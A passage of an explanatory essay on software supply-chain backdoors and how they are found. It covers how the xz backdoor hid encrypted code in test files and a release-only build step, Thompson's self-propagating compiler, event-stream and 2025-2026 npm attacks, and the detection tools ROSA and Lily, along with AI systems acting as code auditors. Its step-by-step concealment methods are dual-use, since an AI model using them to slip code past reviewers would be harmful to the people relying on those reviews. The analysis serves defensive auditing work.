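By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 they published their first release. Two days later, Jia Tan changed the settings of a Google service that tests open-source programs by fuzzing, so that its bug reports about xz went to Jia Tan. In July Jia Tan disabled, for those tests, an xz feature that the backdoor later relied on to start. Cox acknowledges that this change may have been innocent.

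Jia Tan added the harmful code on 23 February 2024, almost 28 months after submitting a first patch. By then Jia Tan had done real work for more than two years and no longer needed a reviewer's approval. The Minnesota researchers, by contrast, had sent only a few emails under false names.

### What was in the repository and what was not

Jia Tan kept the two parts of the attack in different places. The harmful program itself was in the project's public repository, the online store that holds the code and a record of every change to it, but in a form nobody could read. xz comes with a folder of test files, samples of compressed data used to check that the program can handle them, including some that are deliberately damaged. According to a note in the folder, written long before Jia Tan joined, people had made many of these files by hand and no better source code for them existed. Jia Tan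 added a few more, with the harmful code compressed and encrypted inside. Freund pointed out in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), the message that made the attack public, that no test in the first affected release used the new files.

The other part was a script that extracted the code from the test files and built it into the finished program. The line that started this process was only in the release archives, the packaged versions of xz that distributions download. *The xz attack shell script* (Cox, 2024) explains that such archives normally contain some support files that the repository lacks, so an extra one was not suspicious in itself.

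Anyone who built xz from the repository therefore got a working program without the backdoor. The archive version also worked, but it included the backdoor if it was built on the most common type of Linux machine as part of making a Debian or Fedora package. Freund thought the attacker had probably added the packaging condition to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce.

Several distributions had modified OpenSSH, the program that administrators use to log in to computers remotely, in a way that also loaded xz, a compression library that OpenSSH does not otherwise need. The backdoor used this to let the attacker run any command on such a computer without logging in.

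Another of Jia Tan's harmful changes was in plain text. When somebody builds xz, a tiny program checks whether the computer supports Landlock, a Linux feature that limits what a program can do. On 28 February Jia Tan added a subtle typo to this tiny program so that it could never run, and the build would always treat Landlock as missing. The repository lists Collin as the person who entered the change, and Cox thinks Collin probably overlooked the typo. The same kind of mundane error got past Wheeler's countermeasures in the vote-counting contest.

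### Half a second

Andres Freund, a developer of the database program PostgreSQL, found the backdoor by accident after noticing odd symptoms over several weeks on computers running a development version of Debian. Remote logins used a lot of processing power, and Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory, reported errors. With the new version of xz, rejecting a login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. The backdoor was slow because it searched long lists of function names each time it started.

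Freund, who claimed no expertise in security, at first suspected that someone had tampered with Debian's copy of xz, but then found that the problem came from xz itself. He told Debian privately on 28 March, 33 days after the first harmful release, and published the message the next day.

By then the backdoor was in Debian's development versions and in test versions of Fedora. Red Hat, the company behind Fedora, later said that very few systems were affected. That number might have grown within a few more weeks. Jia Tan had been emailing a developer to get the new xz into the next Fedora. On 25 March "Hans Jansen", who had supplied a patch that the backdoor relied on and doesn't seem to exist outside this episode, asked Debian to take the latest version, and Debian did so two days later. Jia Tan asked Ubuntu to do the same on the day Freund raised the alarm.

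Others saw a symptom before Freund did. On 4 March, users of Red Hat's distributions began to get Valgrind errors from the function through which the backdoor started. Jia Tan published a supposed fix, then actually fixed the errors by replacing the test files, on the pretext that the new ones would be easier to reproduce. Cox calls the supposed fix "a misdirection, but an effective one". People had noticed that something was wrong and accepted an explanation from the person responsible, much as Yee's reviewers had found it hard to stay suspicious of a friendly author.

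The attack also came close to failing without anyone detecting it. On 29 February a developer proposed that the component connecting OpenSSH to xz stop loading the xz library. This was one of a series of changes to remove unnecessary dependencies, and nothing in Cox's timeline suggests that the developer suspected xz. The change went through on 5 March and would apparently have disabled the backdoor once distributions adopted it. Yee's advice to keep programs small also applies here, because malicious code in a library can't compromise a program that doesn't load it.

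### Why nobody found it by reading

Anyone could have downloaded every file in the attack, but nobody reported finding the backdoor by reading them. This counts against the idea that public code automatically gets enough scrutiny. The case doesn't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many people opened the new test files or compared the archive with the repository in those 33 days. Quite possibly no one did, as the attacker was one of the project's two maintainers and the other was short of time.

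The backdoor would have been hard to find even for a reader who looked at the files. Cox knew the altered support file was malicious but still found the changes fairly plausible, because legitimate files of this type are also hard to follow. The code inside the test files was encrypted, so a reader would have had to suspect it was there before they could read it.

An auditor could have refused to accept any file that people can't read, as Wheeler suggested for obfuscated code. This rule would have been difficult for xz, because a compression program needs damaged files for its tests. The developers could have followed it by writing a short, readable program to generate those files, and a reviewer could have checked that program. Models turned into code may need a similar rule. If the readable program still relies on large tables of numbers from the original network, an auditor who reads only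 the code may be in the same position as someone who read all of xz except the test files.

### Thompson's compiler

Even someone who had read and understood every file in the xz repository would not have found the line that activated the backdoor, because it wasn't there. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described an extreme version of this problem in a lecture in 1984. As explained earlier, a compiler can insert harmful code that is missing from a program's source. The obvious response is to read the compiler's source as well. Thompson, in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed how an attacker could defeat this:

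1. The attacker changes the compiler so that it adds a backdoor whenever it compiles the program that handles logins.
2. The attacker makes a further change, so that whenever the compiler compiles a new version of itself, it inserts both changes into the result.
3. The attacker compiles this altered compiler once, installs it, and deletes both changes from its source.

The source code of both the login program and the compiler is now clean. But the compiler must itself be compiled, normally with its previous version, so anyone who compiles the clean source with the installed compiler gets another infected compiler. Reading the source of both programs would not reveal the backdoor, because it exists only in the compiled files.

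Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself" (quoted in Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson*, 2015). The same attack could work through other programs that process programs, or through code built into a computer's hardware, and he expected it to be harder to detect at each lower level.

Thompson also carried out the attack inside the organisation where he worked. According to *Trusting Trust*, a page of notes on the lecture, a mistake in the backdoor made the compiler's file grow by one byte every time it compiled itself, and a colleague noticed. The colleagues rebuilt the compiler another way and unintentionally removed the backdoor.

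### Rebuilding a program to check it

The usual remedy for a mismatch between the source and the program is a reproducible build. Two people who compile the same source often get slightly different files, because compilers record details such as the date or a folder name. Developers can remove these differences, so that everyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file. If the published program differs from that file, somebody has altered the program or the tools. The check doesn't require understanding the code, and a single honest person who makes it can expose a mismatch. The British auditors of Huawei's products needed such a check and couldn't do it reliably.

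Reproducible builds alone would not have exposed the xz backdoor. Distributions built xz from the release archive, and repeating the build from that archive would have produced the same backdoored file. Distributions would have had to build from the repository, as Arch Linux began doing on the day Freund raised the alarm, or check every file in the archive against the repository. Either would have kept out the script, but the encrypted code would still have been in the test files. Jia Tan seems to have been familiar with reproducible builds, since the second patch from that name, in November 2021, fixed an apparent problem with them.

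Rebuilding also fails against Thompson's attack if everyone uses the same infected compiler, because they all get the same infected result. Wheeler's 2009 dissertation deals with this by using a second, unrelated compiler. The auditor compiles the suspect compiler's source with the unrelated one, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler came from that source, the final file should be identical to the suspect compiler. If the two files differ, the suspect compiler may contain something that its source does not. An attacker would have to infect both compilers in compatible ways to escape this check.

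These comparisons only confirm that auditors are reading the source of the program that runs, and the auditors still have to find any harmful behaviour in that source.

### The Linux kernel attempt of 2003

Comparing copies did expose a 2003 attempt to add a backdoor to the Linux kernel by leaving out an equals sign. The kernel's official code was in a system called BitKeeper. Some developers disliked BitKeeper, so Larry McVoy, whose company made it, also provided a copy in an older system. According to Freedom to Tinker (2013), every approved change came with a pointer to the record of its approval. On 4 November 2003, an intruder apparently broke into the server that held the copy and added two lines directly to it, under a known developer's name.

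A nightly automatic check compared the copy on the server with the one McVoy's company had sent there, and flagged the altered file. McVoy said the company found and corrected the problem within 24 hours. McVoy announced the problem in *BK2CVS problem* (McVoy, 2003), a thread on the kernel's mailing list, calling it an annoyance and "not a big deal".

When another developer in the thread asked what had changed, McVoy posted the two lines. He had missed the trick in them, despite knowing that an intruder had probably put them there. Ten minutes later one developer remarked that they looked odd, and within half an hour two others had recognised them as a backdoor. In this case, readers found the flaw quickly once they had only two lines to read and a strong reason to distrust them. The automatic check had isolated the lines and given readers that reason, without analysing what the code did.

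Developers disagreed about how dangerous the change had been. Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel project, said it could not have reached an official release, because the people whose work he merged automatically didn't use the copy, and changes to core files sent by email would be read first. McVoy thought that someone working from the copy could have unknowingly sent in the backdoor as part of a larger patch. If he was right, the final check would have been a reviewer who had no reason to suspect those two lines.

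A user performed a similar check on a script distributed by Codecov, a company whose tools measure how thoroughly programmers test their code. According to Xygeni's *XZ Backdoor Attack*, the user warned Codecov in April 2021 that the script did not match its published checksum, a short value calculated from a file's contents.

### event-stream

The attack on event-stream, a popular npm package, resembled the one on xz but happened more than five years earlier. A contributor called right9ctrl made a series of useful changes, and the original author handed over the package. In September 2018 the new owner released a version that depended on another package, flatmap-stream, which existed only for the attack. CNCF's *The event-stream vulnerability* notes that the files in flatmap-stream looked innocent on GitHub, where programmers would normally read them. The harmful code was in the version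 that npm distributed.

The attacker wanted to steal from people who used Copay, an app for storing bitcoin. According to npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018), the code acted only on the computers of Copay's developers, and only when they were preparing a new release. It then altered the app to steal the keys of accounts that held more than 100 bitcoin or 1,000 bitcoin cash. Part of the code was encrypted with a key taken from Copay's own files, so other people who installed the package would not have seen its behaviour or its decrypted text. Copay's developers shipped the harmful code in several versions of the app.

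The attack was discovered because the attacker had used an old encryption function. In October, a new version of Node.js, the software that runs such packages, began to show a warning about that function. Users of a common programming tool that relied on event-stream started to see the warning for no obvious reason. According to the security company Snyk, one of them, Ayrton Sparling, reported the strange dependency on 20 November, and people who examined it soon realised it was malicious. The harmful version had been public for 72 days by then, and npm removed it six days later.

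### Stolen accounts in 2025 and 2026

Most of the large attacks since then have been faster and cruder. The attackers did not spend years earning trust but stole the accounts of people who already had it:

- In September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm. It stole developers' passwords and keys, then used them to publish infected versions of their packages. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) counted more than 500 infected packages. The security company Socket disclosed the attack on 15 September, and two weeks later the number was still growing, according to CERT/CC's *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (2025).
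- In March 2026 Socket and another security company, Endor Labs, discovered an attack on PyPI's Telnyx package, which Poireault (2026) covered in *TeamPCP Targets Telnyx Package in Latest Software Supply Chain Attack*.
- On 1 June an attacker used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account to compromise at least 32 of the company's npm packages, according to the researchers at Unit 42.
- In August a relative of Shai-Hulud called ChainDrop infected over 400 npm packages, which people installed two billion times a month (Muncaster (2026) in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*). TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* gave a higher count and credited the security company Aikido with the discovery.
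- In October attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a package for working with language models. Arghire (2026), in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*, reported that they had used stolen access to GitHub both to submit the packages and to approve them.
- In November attackers took over Microsoft's Agent Framework package on PyPI and published two malicious versions 33 minutes apart. They contained a program that stole passwords and keys every time Python started, as described in Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes*.

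The attack on LiteLLM is a warning about relying on approval by a second person. This approval is supposed to mean that two people have looked at the change, but a computer can only check that two accounts have agreed to it.

Records of where a package came from have a similar weakness. With npm's "trusted publishing", an approved build system publishes the package and attaches a record of its origin. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a compromised package from September 2026 whose record was valid. An attacker who controls the source or the build system can produce a harmful package with a valid record.

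Security companies reported most of these attacks, and since they sell automatic scanning, a scanner probably detected many of them first. Worms are also easy to notice, because they change hundreds of packages at once. But even quick detection can be too late for a popular package. Two billion installations a month is about 2.8 million an hour. Many of those installations use an older version and so avoid the harmful one, but an attack that lasts an hour could still reach a great many computers.

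Quieter attacks last longer. The attackers behind the indexed-btree package avoided install scripts, which are an obvious place to look, and hid their code in the part of the package that runs later. The package had millions of downloads before npm removed it, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026). *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes another campaign, which began in August 2023 and was discovered around October 2026. In those three years the attackers published eight malicious packages, whose 40,000 downloads were few enough to attract little attention.

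### What a count of known attacks leaves out

Researchers at the data company Databricks studied roughly 5,400 malicious npm packages published between December 2025 and October 2026. Only 7% were legitimate packages that attackers had taken over, but these accounted for more than 99% of the downloads, according to EconoTimes' *Compromised npm packages account for most exposure in study* (2026). Attackers had created the rest. They had added or changed an installation script in 78% of the compromised versions, compared with 4% of the packages they had created. A rule that automatically flags such changes would therefore catch most of the dangerous cases in the study, but it would miss attacks that avoid installation scripts and would also flag changes by honest developers.

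The Databricks researchers counted a package only if their scanner had detected it and another source, such as a public warning, supported the finding. This keeps false alarms out of the data but excludes anything the scanner missed. The security company Sonatype had a far larger count, finding 454,648 new malicious packages across several registries in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 454,000+ Malicious Open Source Packages*. Totals also depend heavily on a few attackers. A single campaign produced 78% of the malicious versions that Databricks confirmed in August.

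Studies of detection times can include only backdoors that someone has found, so they make detection look faster than it is. Suppose attackers plant 1,000 backdoors on the same day. Half are crude, and scanners find them within a day. The other half are careful, and each has a 5% chance of being found in the first year. After a year, people would have found about 525 backdoors, and a study of these would report that 95% were found within a day. The true figure is 50%, and about 475 backdoors would still be in place.

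The same problem affects conclusions about how people find backdoors. People found the xz backdoor because logins were slow, the event-stream one because of a puzzling warning, and the one in Thompson's compiler because a file was growing. In each case the attacker had made a small technical mistake, and someone curious followed it up. Attackers who avoid such mistakes don't appear in this list. If the xz backdoor had started faster, Freund would have had less reason to investigate.

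Famous cases may also understate how many backdoors reviewers stop by reading code, because an attack seldom becomes public when a reviewer rejects the harmful patch. The reviewer may not even realise that the patch was an attack, as happened with the flawed patches from Minnesota. In xz and event-stream, however, the attackers already had the right to publish, and something other than reading the code first exposed the backdoors.

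## AI systems and automatic tools as code auditors

Fatigue, lack of time and trust in the author explain many of the failures described so far. Yee's reviewers got tired, and few people seem to have opened the new test files in xz. Software doesn't get tired, and running it on another thousand files costs relatively little. Misplaced trust is harder to rule out, because a language model reads the names and comments that an author chose, just as a person does. The small models that Le and colleagues tested also did worse on obfuscated code.

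### Old flaws in PHP

The evidence is strongest for accidental flaws. On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language used by nearly 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two flaws that let an attacker take over a web server without a password. Both had existed for decades. Sabin (2026), in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*, took the discovery as proof that AI can find critical flaws that humans missed for that long.

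People had not completely missed the bugs, though. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports the PHP Foundation's account, which traces one flaw's history to 2024, when PHP had its first outside security audit in several years. The security team couldn't agree on a fix, because each option risked breaking other software or creating new problems. Nobody knew how to use the flaw to run code on a server, and the few developers who understood that part of PHP had other work. Work on the fix stalled and restarted for months.

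On 11 August 2026 a researcher at the security company Calif reported both flaws. According to *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026), Calif found them through Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to restricted cybersecurity models. The PHP Foundation said that the new reports made the full impact clear, and its security team made the fix its top priority.

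The AI-assisted audits mainly showed what an attacker could do with the flaw from 2024. This is still a large contribution, since the Hack-a-Vote auditors noticed the faulty comparison of candidates but missed this step. It is less clear how much of the work the AI models did. Sabin says the researchers found the flaws "partly" with an OpenAI model, and Calif credited a human researcher with the initial discovery.

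### What it means to find what people missed

Flaws that have survived in code for decades have escaped every check people made, so they are mostly ones that people are bad at finding or never looked for. A new kind of auditor can find many of them without being better than people overall.

Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and people find 80% of them, leaving 200. A model that also finds 80%, independently of what people found, then catches 160 of the remaining flaws. Journalists would report that AI had found 160 flaws that people had missed for years. People would likewise have found 160 flaws missed by the model if it had gone first, but nobody runs the test in that order on old code.

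The model would still have one clear advantage because someone can run it on all of the code. At Yee's rate of 12 minutes a line, people could never read most software even once. A model that judges each line no better than a person will find many more flaws if it reads a hundred times as many lines.

A benchmark has an answer key, so it can be used to calculate a detection rate. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20% of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym, an academic benchmark, at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. But an answer key can only include known flaws, so the 85% may not apply to flaws that both people and models tend to overlook.

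### More findings than people can check

The number of newly recorded flaws has risen sharply as people search for them more. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 vulnerabilities published in 2026 by 13 November. A different count gives 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the new ones to searches with AI. Attackers are known to have exploited only about 1.4% of the flaws, a share that has stayed roughly constant.

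Hinton (2026) reports in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* that security researchers at Cisco Talos expect the surge in vulnerability counts to level off once AI has worked through the existing code. If it does, that will show only that the models have found most of what they can find. The remaining code may still contain flaws, and a stronger model could start another surge by finding them.

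Finding flaws has become much faster than checking and fixing them. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. By 2 November, Anthropic's models had found 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). Outside reviewers had checked 6,376 and confirmed 6,009, or 94%.

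A share of 94% is high enough that false alarms, once typical of AI bug reports, are no longer the main problem. But it covers only about one in six of the candidates, and the rest may include more false alarms if reviewers started with the most promising. It also leaves out the flaws that the models missed, so it is not a detection rate.

Anthropic also offers a free scanning service that leaves more of the checking to software maintainers, some of whom have been less impressed than the reviewers. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports from this service were not vulnerabilities. Some of the 19 may still have been ordinary bugs, and developers can disagree about what counts as a vulnerability.

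VulnCheck also pointed out that Anthropic's public list showed only 217 flaws as fixed. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's criticism with Anthropic's own figures and judged it only partly justified. The list covers open-source projects, so it leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft find and fix in their own products. The count of fixes has also grown, but by the end of November Anthropic had confirmed fixes for only 629 of 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 projects, or about one in eight, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

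Anthropic says that the limit is how many of the models' findings people can check. By October, after six months of scanning, it had checked about 6,000 candidates. At that rate, checking the 31,590 candidates that remained in November would take more than two and a half years, even if the models found nothing new. OpenAI also relies on people for this step, and says on its *Patch the Planet* page that security engineers review findings before maintainers see them.

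With AI, audits are much less limited by how much code people can read, but people now spend their time on the AI's reports. If most reports are true, this is worthwhile for an auditor who has to approve or reject one program, because the auditor can refuse the program until its author has dealt with every report.

### How ROSA looks for backdoors

Most of the flaws above are mistakes, but some researchers have adapted fuzzing to find deliberate backdoors. An ordinary fuzzer runs a program on generated inputs and detects mostly crashes. A well-made backdoor doesn't crash the program, so a fuzzer could trigger it without anyone noticing.

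*ROSA* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues, 2025) solves this by recording system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file or start another program. Its main example is sudo, a tool that runs a command with another user's rights if the password is correct. All wrong passwords should lead to the same system calls, which print an error message. If someone has added a secret password to the code, entering it makes sudo run the command, which requires different system calls.

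ROSA does not need a description of how the program should behave. It works in three steps:

1. A fuzzer runs the program for one minute on many different inputs, and ROSA records what the program does with each.
2. The fuzzer continues for hours. ROSA matches each new input with a similar one from the first minute and compares their system calls.
3. If the calls differ, ROSA reports the input, and a person decides whether the difference is harmless.

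The first step is short because ROSA treats everything in it as normal, including a backdoor if the fuzzer triggers it. The fuzzer did so in about 6% of runs, but this never prevented ROSA from finding the backdoor later.

Modern fuzzers can find a program's secret nine-character password by splitting the password comparison into single characters and detecting when each one is right. This takes at most 9 × 256 = 2,304 guesses, whereas guessing the whole password at once could take up to 256⁹, or about 5 × 10²¹.

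Kokkonis and colleagues tested ROSA, a tool for finding backdoors, on 17 backdoors. Seven were real, including four from internet routers, and the researchers had planted the other ten. ROSA worked on the compiled programs, so nobody had to read source code. It found the backdoor in 156 of 180 eight-hour runs (87%), after an hour and a half on average. A person had to check about seven reports per program, at roughly two minutes each. Stringer, an older tool that uses static analysis to look for suspicious text in a program, found only 4 of the 17 and left an average of 308 pieces of text to check.

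ROSA recognised the backdoor whenever the fuzzer produced its trigger, but in all 24 failed runs the fuzzer never did. With the standard starting inputs, ROSA missed one router's backdoor in all ten runs. It found that backdoor in seven of ten runs only after the researchers chose starting inputs aimed at web addresses, a likely place for a trigger. An auditor of an unknown program would have to guess which inputs to target.

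The test left out the xz backdoor, because only someone with the attacker's secret key can trigger it and no fuzzer could guess the key in a realistic time. This is a practical example of the limit that Goldwasser and colleagues proved for auditors who can only try inputs. The 87% therefore applies only to backdoors that a fuzzer has some chance of triggering.

### How Lily checks changes

ROSA is too slow to run on every change to a program, and somebody has to look through its false alarms. Lily, a later tool by members of the same team, compares the new version of a program with the previous one and takes only ten minutes. Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026), in *Not In My Git Yard*, designed it to raise an alarm only if an input makes the new version do something that meets two conditions:

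- It is unusual for the new version, compared with how that version handles a collection of inputs from earlier checks.
- It is new, because the old version does not do it when given the same input.

A backdoor tends to make a program behave in a way that is both new and unusual. A new feature that logs every action soon looks usual, while a rarely used function may already have been in the old version. In 2011, for example, attackers replaced a release of vsFTPd, a file-transfer program, with one that gave full control of the computer to anyone who entered a username containing a smiley, ":)". In the earlier version, a smiley had no special effect.

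When Lily raises an alarm, it lists the changed lines that the input reached and that led to the suspicious system calls. The tampered release of vsFTPd differed from the previous one by 1,407 lines in five files, and Lily narrowed these down to seven lines in one file. In larger programs, where two releases can differ by millions of lines, its reports averaged no more than 12 lines. The automatic check on the Linux kernel in 2003 left a similarly short piece of code for people to read.

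The researchers ran Lily 20 times on each change. They had checked by hand that the safe changes were free of backdoors.

| | Backdoored | Detection rate | Safe | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commits (single recorded changes) | 13 | 90% | 432 | 0.2% |
| Releases | 50 | 83% | 50 | 4.3% |

Both conditions were necessary. With only the first, Lily raised false alarms in 14% of runs on safe commits and 20% on safe releases. With only the second, those rates were 10% and 58%.

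These are the best figures in the evidence so far, because they give a detection rate and a false alarm rate for the same tool on the same programs. The releases also show that a single average can mislead, since 40 of the 43 false alarms came from two releases of one sound library. Lily flagged both every time, so running it again would not have helped. The misses were more random. Lily found every backdoor in at least one of its 20 runs, although for three programs with older testing tools it did so in only about 40% of runs on releases.

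The test was probably easier than real use. The researchers who built Lily also assembled the 13 backdoors and wrote ten of them. The 50 backdoored releases were made by planting the same 13 backdoors in different versions. Lily can only find a backdoor in a new change, so someone has to audit the existing program first.

Both tools also look for programs that harm by doing something unusual to the computer they run on. A voting program that gives Kerry's votes to Bush still reads a list of votes and prints a total, so it can make the same system calls as an honest program and differ only in the numbers it prints. A model turned into code would be similar, since its harmful behaviour would mostly be in its answers. The tools could still help check the software around the model. But to test the answers this way, an auditor would need some other means of telling a bad answer from a good one.

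### When the author and the auditor are similar models

AI reviewers that read the code don't have this restriction, because they can consider what a program is for. In *CyberDual* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three AI reviewers caught between 85% and 91% of 1,088 flaws that AI systems had planted in open-source software.

In Segerie and Gédéon's plan, AI systems would write the code of other AI systems, and AI would probably have to review much of it too. Two models trained on much the same text may treat the same code as normal, so one could overlook a mistake that the other made unintentionally, much as the Python symbol in Wheeler's collection misleads people who know other programming languages. A second AI reviewer of the same kind would then add little.

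Agreement between similar auditors can also make a program seem cleaner than it is. There is a standard way to estimate how many flaws two independent auditors have left behind, which biologists also use to count fish in a lake. If one auditor finds a flaws, the other finds b, and c of these are the same, the estimated total is

a × b / c.

Suppose each of two models finds 100 flaws, and 80 are the same. The estimated total is 100 × 100 / 80 = 125. The models have found 120 different flaws between them, so only about five seem to be left. But if the program has another 125 flaws of a kind that neither model can recognise, the results would be the same and about 130 flaws would be left.

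Greig reports that OpenAI and the security companies Wiz and Trail of Bits also found the PHP flaws in their own audits. When several teams find the same two flaws, it may mean that few others as serious remain, or that similar tools led all the teams to the same places. Krazit reports only that OpenAI, Wiz and another organisation later verified the flaws. If so, their agreement is even weaker evidence that few serious flaws remain.

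Combining methods that fail for different reasons should help more than adding another similar model. A fuzzer fails when it never generates the input that triggers the harmful behaviour, while a reader fails by misunderstanding or skipping a line. Clear names and reassuring comments don't affect a fuzzer, because it doesn't read them. The judges of the 2022 Solidity contest expected a fuzzer to catch the trick they had missed.

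### False alarms in a real project

Even with Lily's low false alarm rate, most of its alarms would be false when backdoors are rare. PHP's developers made 70,810 commits between 2011 and the time of Lily's evaluation. The evaluation describes one attack in that period, in 2021, when someone broke into the project's server and added a backdoor. At Lily's average false alarm rate of 0.2%, checking every commit would have produced about 140 false alarms.

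Lily did worse on PHP than on other programs because it had trouble with very large combined changes. It raised false alarms in 12 of 720 runs on PHP's safe commits, or 1.7%. At that rate, it would have raised nearly 1,200 false alarms in 15 years, or about 80 a year. The true figure might be lower, since the researchers deliberately included more commits that change the code than a random sample would contain.

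Other methods would do worse. Kokkonis and colleagues also cite a machine-learning model that looks for unusual contributor behaviour instead of examining the code. It caught 15 of 19 attacks, but its false alarm rate on PHP was 8.25%, which would mean over 5,800 false alarms on the same history.

Checking Lily's alarms would take little time. At two minutes each, as with ROSA, 1,200 alarms would take 40 hours over 15 years. Keeping people's attention would be harder. Axelsson expected most operators to lose all faith in an alarm once half of its warnings were false, and more than 99% of Lily's would be. PHP's maintainers would have correctly dismissed several hundred alarms in a row before the one for the 2021 backdoor.

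## Neural networks turned into readable programs

The programs described so far had human or AI authors who knew roughly what their code was for. Researchers have also produced programs without such authors, by training neural networks and extracting code from them. They have converted whole networks only when the networks were small, but they have also converted some parts of larger ones.

### How MIPS extracts a program

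MIPS, the method that Michaud and colleagues built, is fully automatic from training to finished Python. It uses a recurrent neural network, which reads a list one item at a time and keeps a memory of a few numbers, called the hidden state. After each item, one function combines the old hidden state with the new item to produce the next hidden state, and another function turns that into an answer. If xᵢ is the item, hᵢ the hidden state and yᵢ the answer, then

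hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ) and yᵢ = g(hᵢ).

Training produces f and g as collections of weights. MIPS looks for short formulas that do the same job:

1. It trains networks of different sizes and keeps the smallest one it can find that gets every test answer right.
2. It simplifies the weights. Many different sets of weights produce exactly the same behaviour, and training ends up with one of them more or less at random. MIPS converts them to a standard form and rounds any weight that is within 0.01 of a whole number.
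3. It looks at the hidden states that occur in practice. If they form a few tight clusters or a regular grid, MIPS labels them with bits or whole numbers and makes a table of which state follows which.
4. It searches for the shortest formulas that reproduce the table and puts them into a Python template.

One network learned to add two binary numbers. Its hidden states formed four clusters, which is how many states two bits can represent. MIPS tried all 24 ways of labelling the clusters and chose the one that gave the shortest program. One bit, a, turned out to be the digit to write down, and the other, b, was the carry. If c and d are the next digits of the two numbers, the program's rules are:

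- a becomes 1 if b + c + d is odd, and 0 otherwise.
- b becomes 1 if b + c + d is more than 1, and 0 otherwise.

To add 3 (011 in binary) and 1 (001), the program works from right to left, adding the carry and the two digits in each column. The carry starts at 0. The right column gives 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, so the program writes 0 and carries 1. The middle column gives 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, so it again writes 0 and carries 1. The left column gives 1 + 0 + 0 = 1, so it writes 1. The answer is 100, or 4. This is ordinary column addition, which the network learned from examples alone.

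MIPS turned neural networks into correct programs for 32 of 62 tasks. Michaud and colleagues had already dropped any task that their networks could not learn perfectly, so the networks worked in the 30 cases where MIPS failed. MIPS extracted a program for addition in binary but not in bases 3 to 7, and it failed on finding the largest number seen so far. In some cases the hidden states were too noisy to label correctly. In others the network stored information on a continuous scale, so there were no separate states to label. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model that saw examples of each task and wrote code directly, solved 30 tasks, but MIPS solved 13 that it did not.

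### Attention heads as programs

Today's language models are transformers, a type of network that MIPS doesn't handle. A transformer contains many attention heads. For each word in a text, an attention head calculates how much information to take from each of the other words, usually only the earlier ones.

In June 2026 Hayes and colleagues published programs for the 1,664 attention heads in four language models, the largest of which has about 3 billion weights. They recorded each head's attention pattern while the model processed simple children's stories, and gave a summary to a more capable language model. For each head, that model wrote a Python function to predict the pattern from the sentence alone, and could revise it once after seeing its best and worst predictions. The library cost about $150 to produce. Many of the programs that fit well are very simple, and a common type assigns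 attention mainly to the first word of the text.

The researchers scored each program by how much its attention pattern overlapped with the head's. Suppose a head puts 80% of its attention on one word and 20% on another, while the program puts all of its attention on the first word. The score adds up the smaller of the two values for each word (0.8 + 0) and divides by the sum of the larger values (1 + 0.2), which gives 67%. In the three models that read from left to right, the best program for each head scored between 69% and 79% on average, although an appendix gives lower figures, 61% and 67%, for two of these models. The programs fitted the fourth model, BERT, less well.

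Hayes and colleagues then replaced real heads with programs, starting with the best matches. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised the models' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict text, by at least 16%. Replacing 30% to 40% of the heads did not significantly lower the models' scores on six multiple-choice tests.

The multiple-choice results are weaker evidence than they seem, because switching the same heads off often did no more harm than replacing them with programs. The two methods gave nearly identical results until about half the heads were replaced or switched off in GPT-2, and about a third in TinyLlama. The programs may have replaced heads that contributed little to these tests. Each test also had only 200 questions, so a model's score could be off by about seven percentage points by chance. The perplexity results are better evidence, since in GPT-2 and the largest model,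 replacing heads with programs did less harm than switching them off at every level tested.

The programs also replaced only the part of an attention head that selects which tokens to read. The network's weights still determined what information the head passed on, and they were still used for the calculations between one set of heads and the next. GPT-2 has about 124 million weights, and its heads use about 14 million of them to select tokens. Replacing 40% of the heads with programs therefore replaces less than 5% of the model's weights.

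### Networks trained to be readable

Extracting a program is easier if researchers restrict the network before training it. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) allowed each part of a transformer to read only certain named variables and to follow only rules that code can state exactly, such as "at position 3, look at position 2". Because training works by making small adjustments, each part can use a mixture of rules at first but gradually has to settle on one. The finished network then translates directly into Python.

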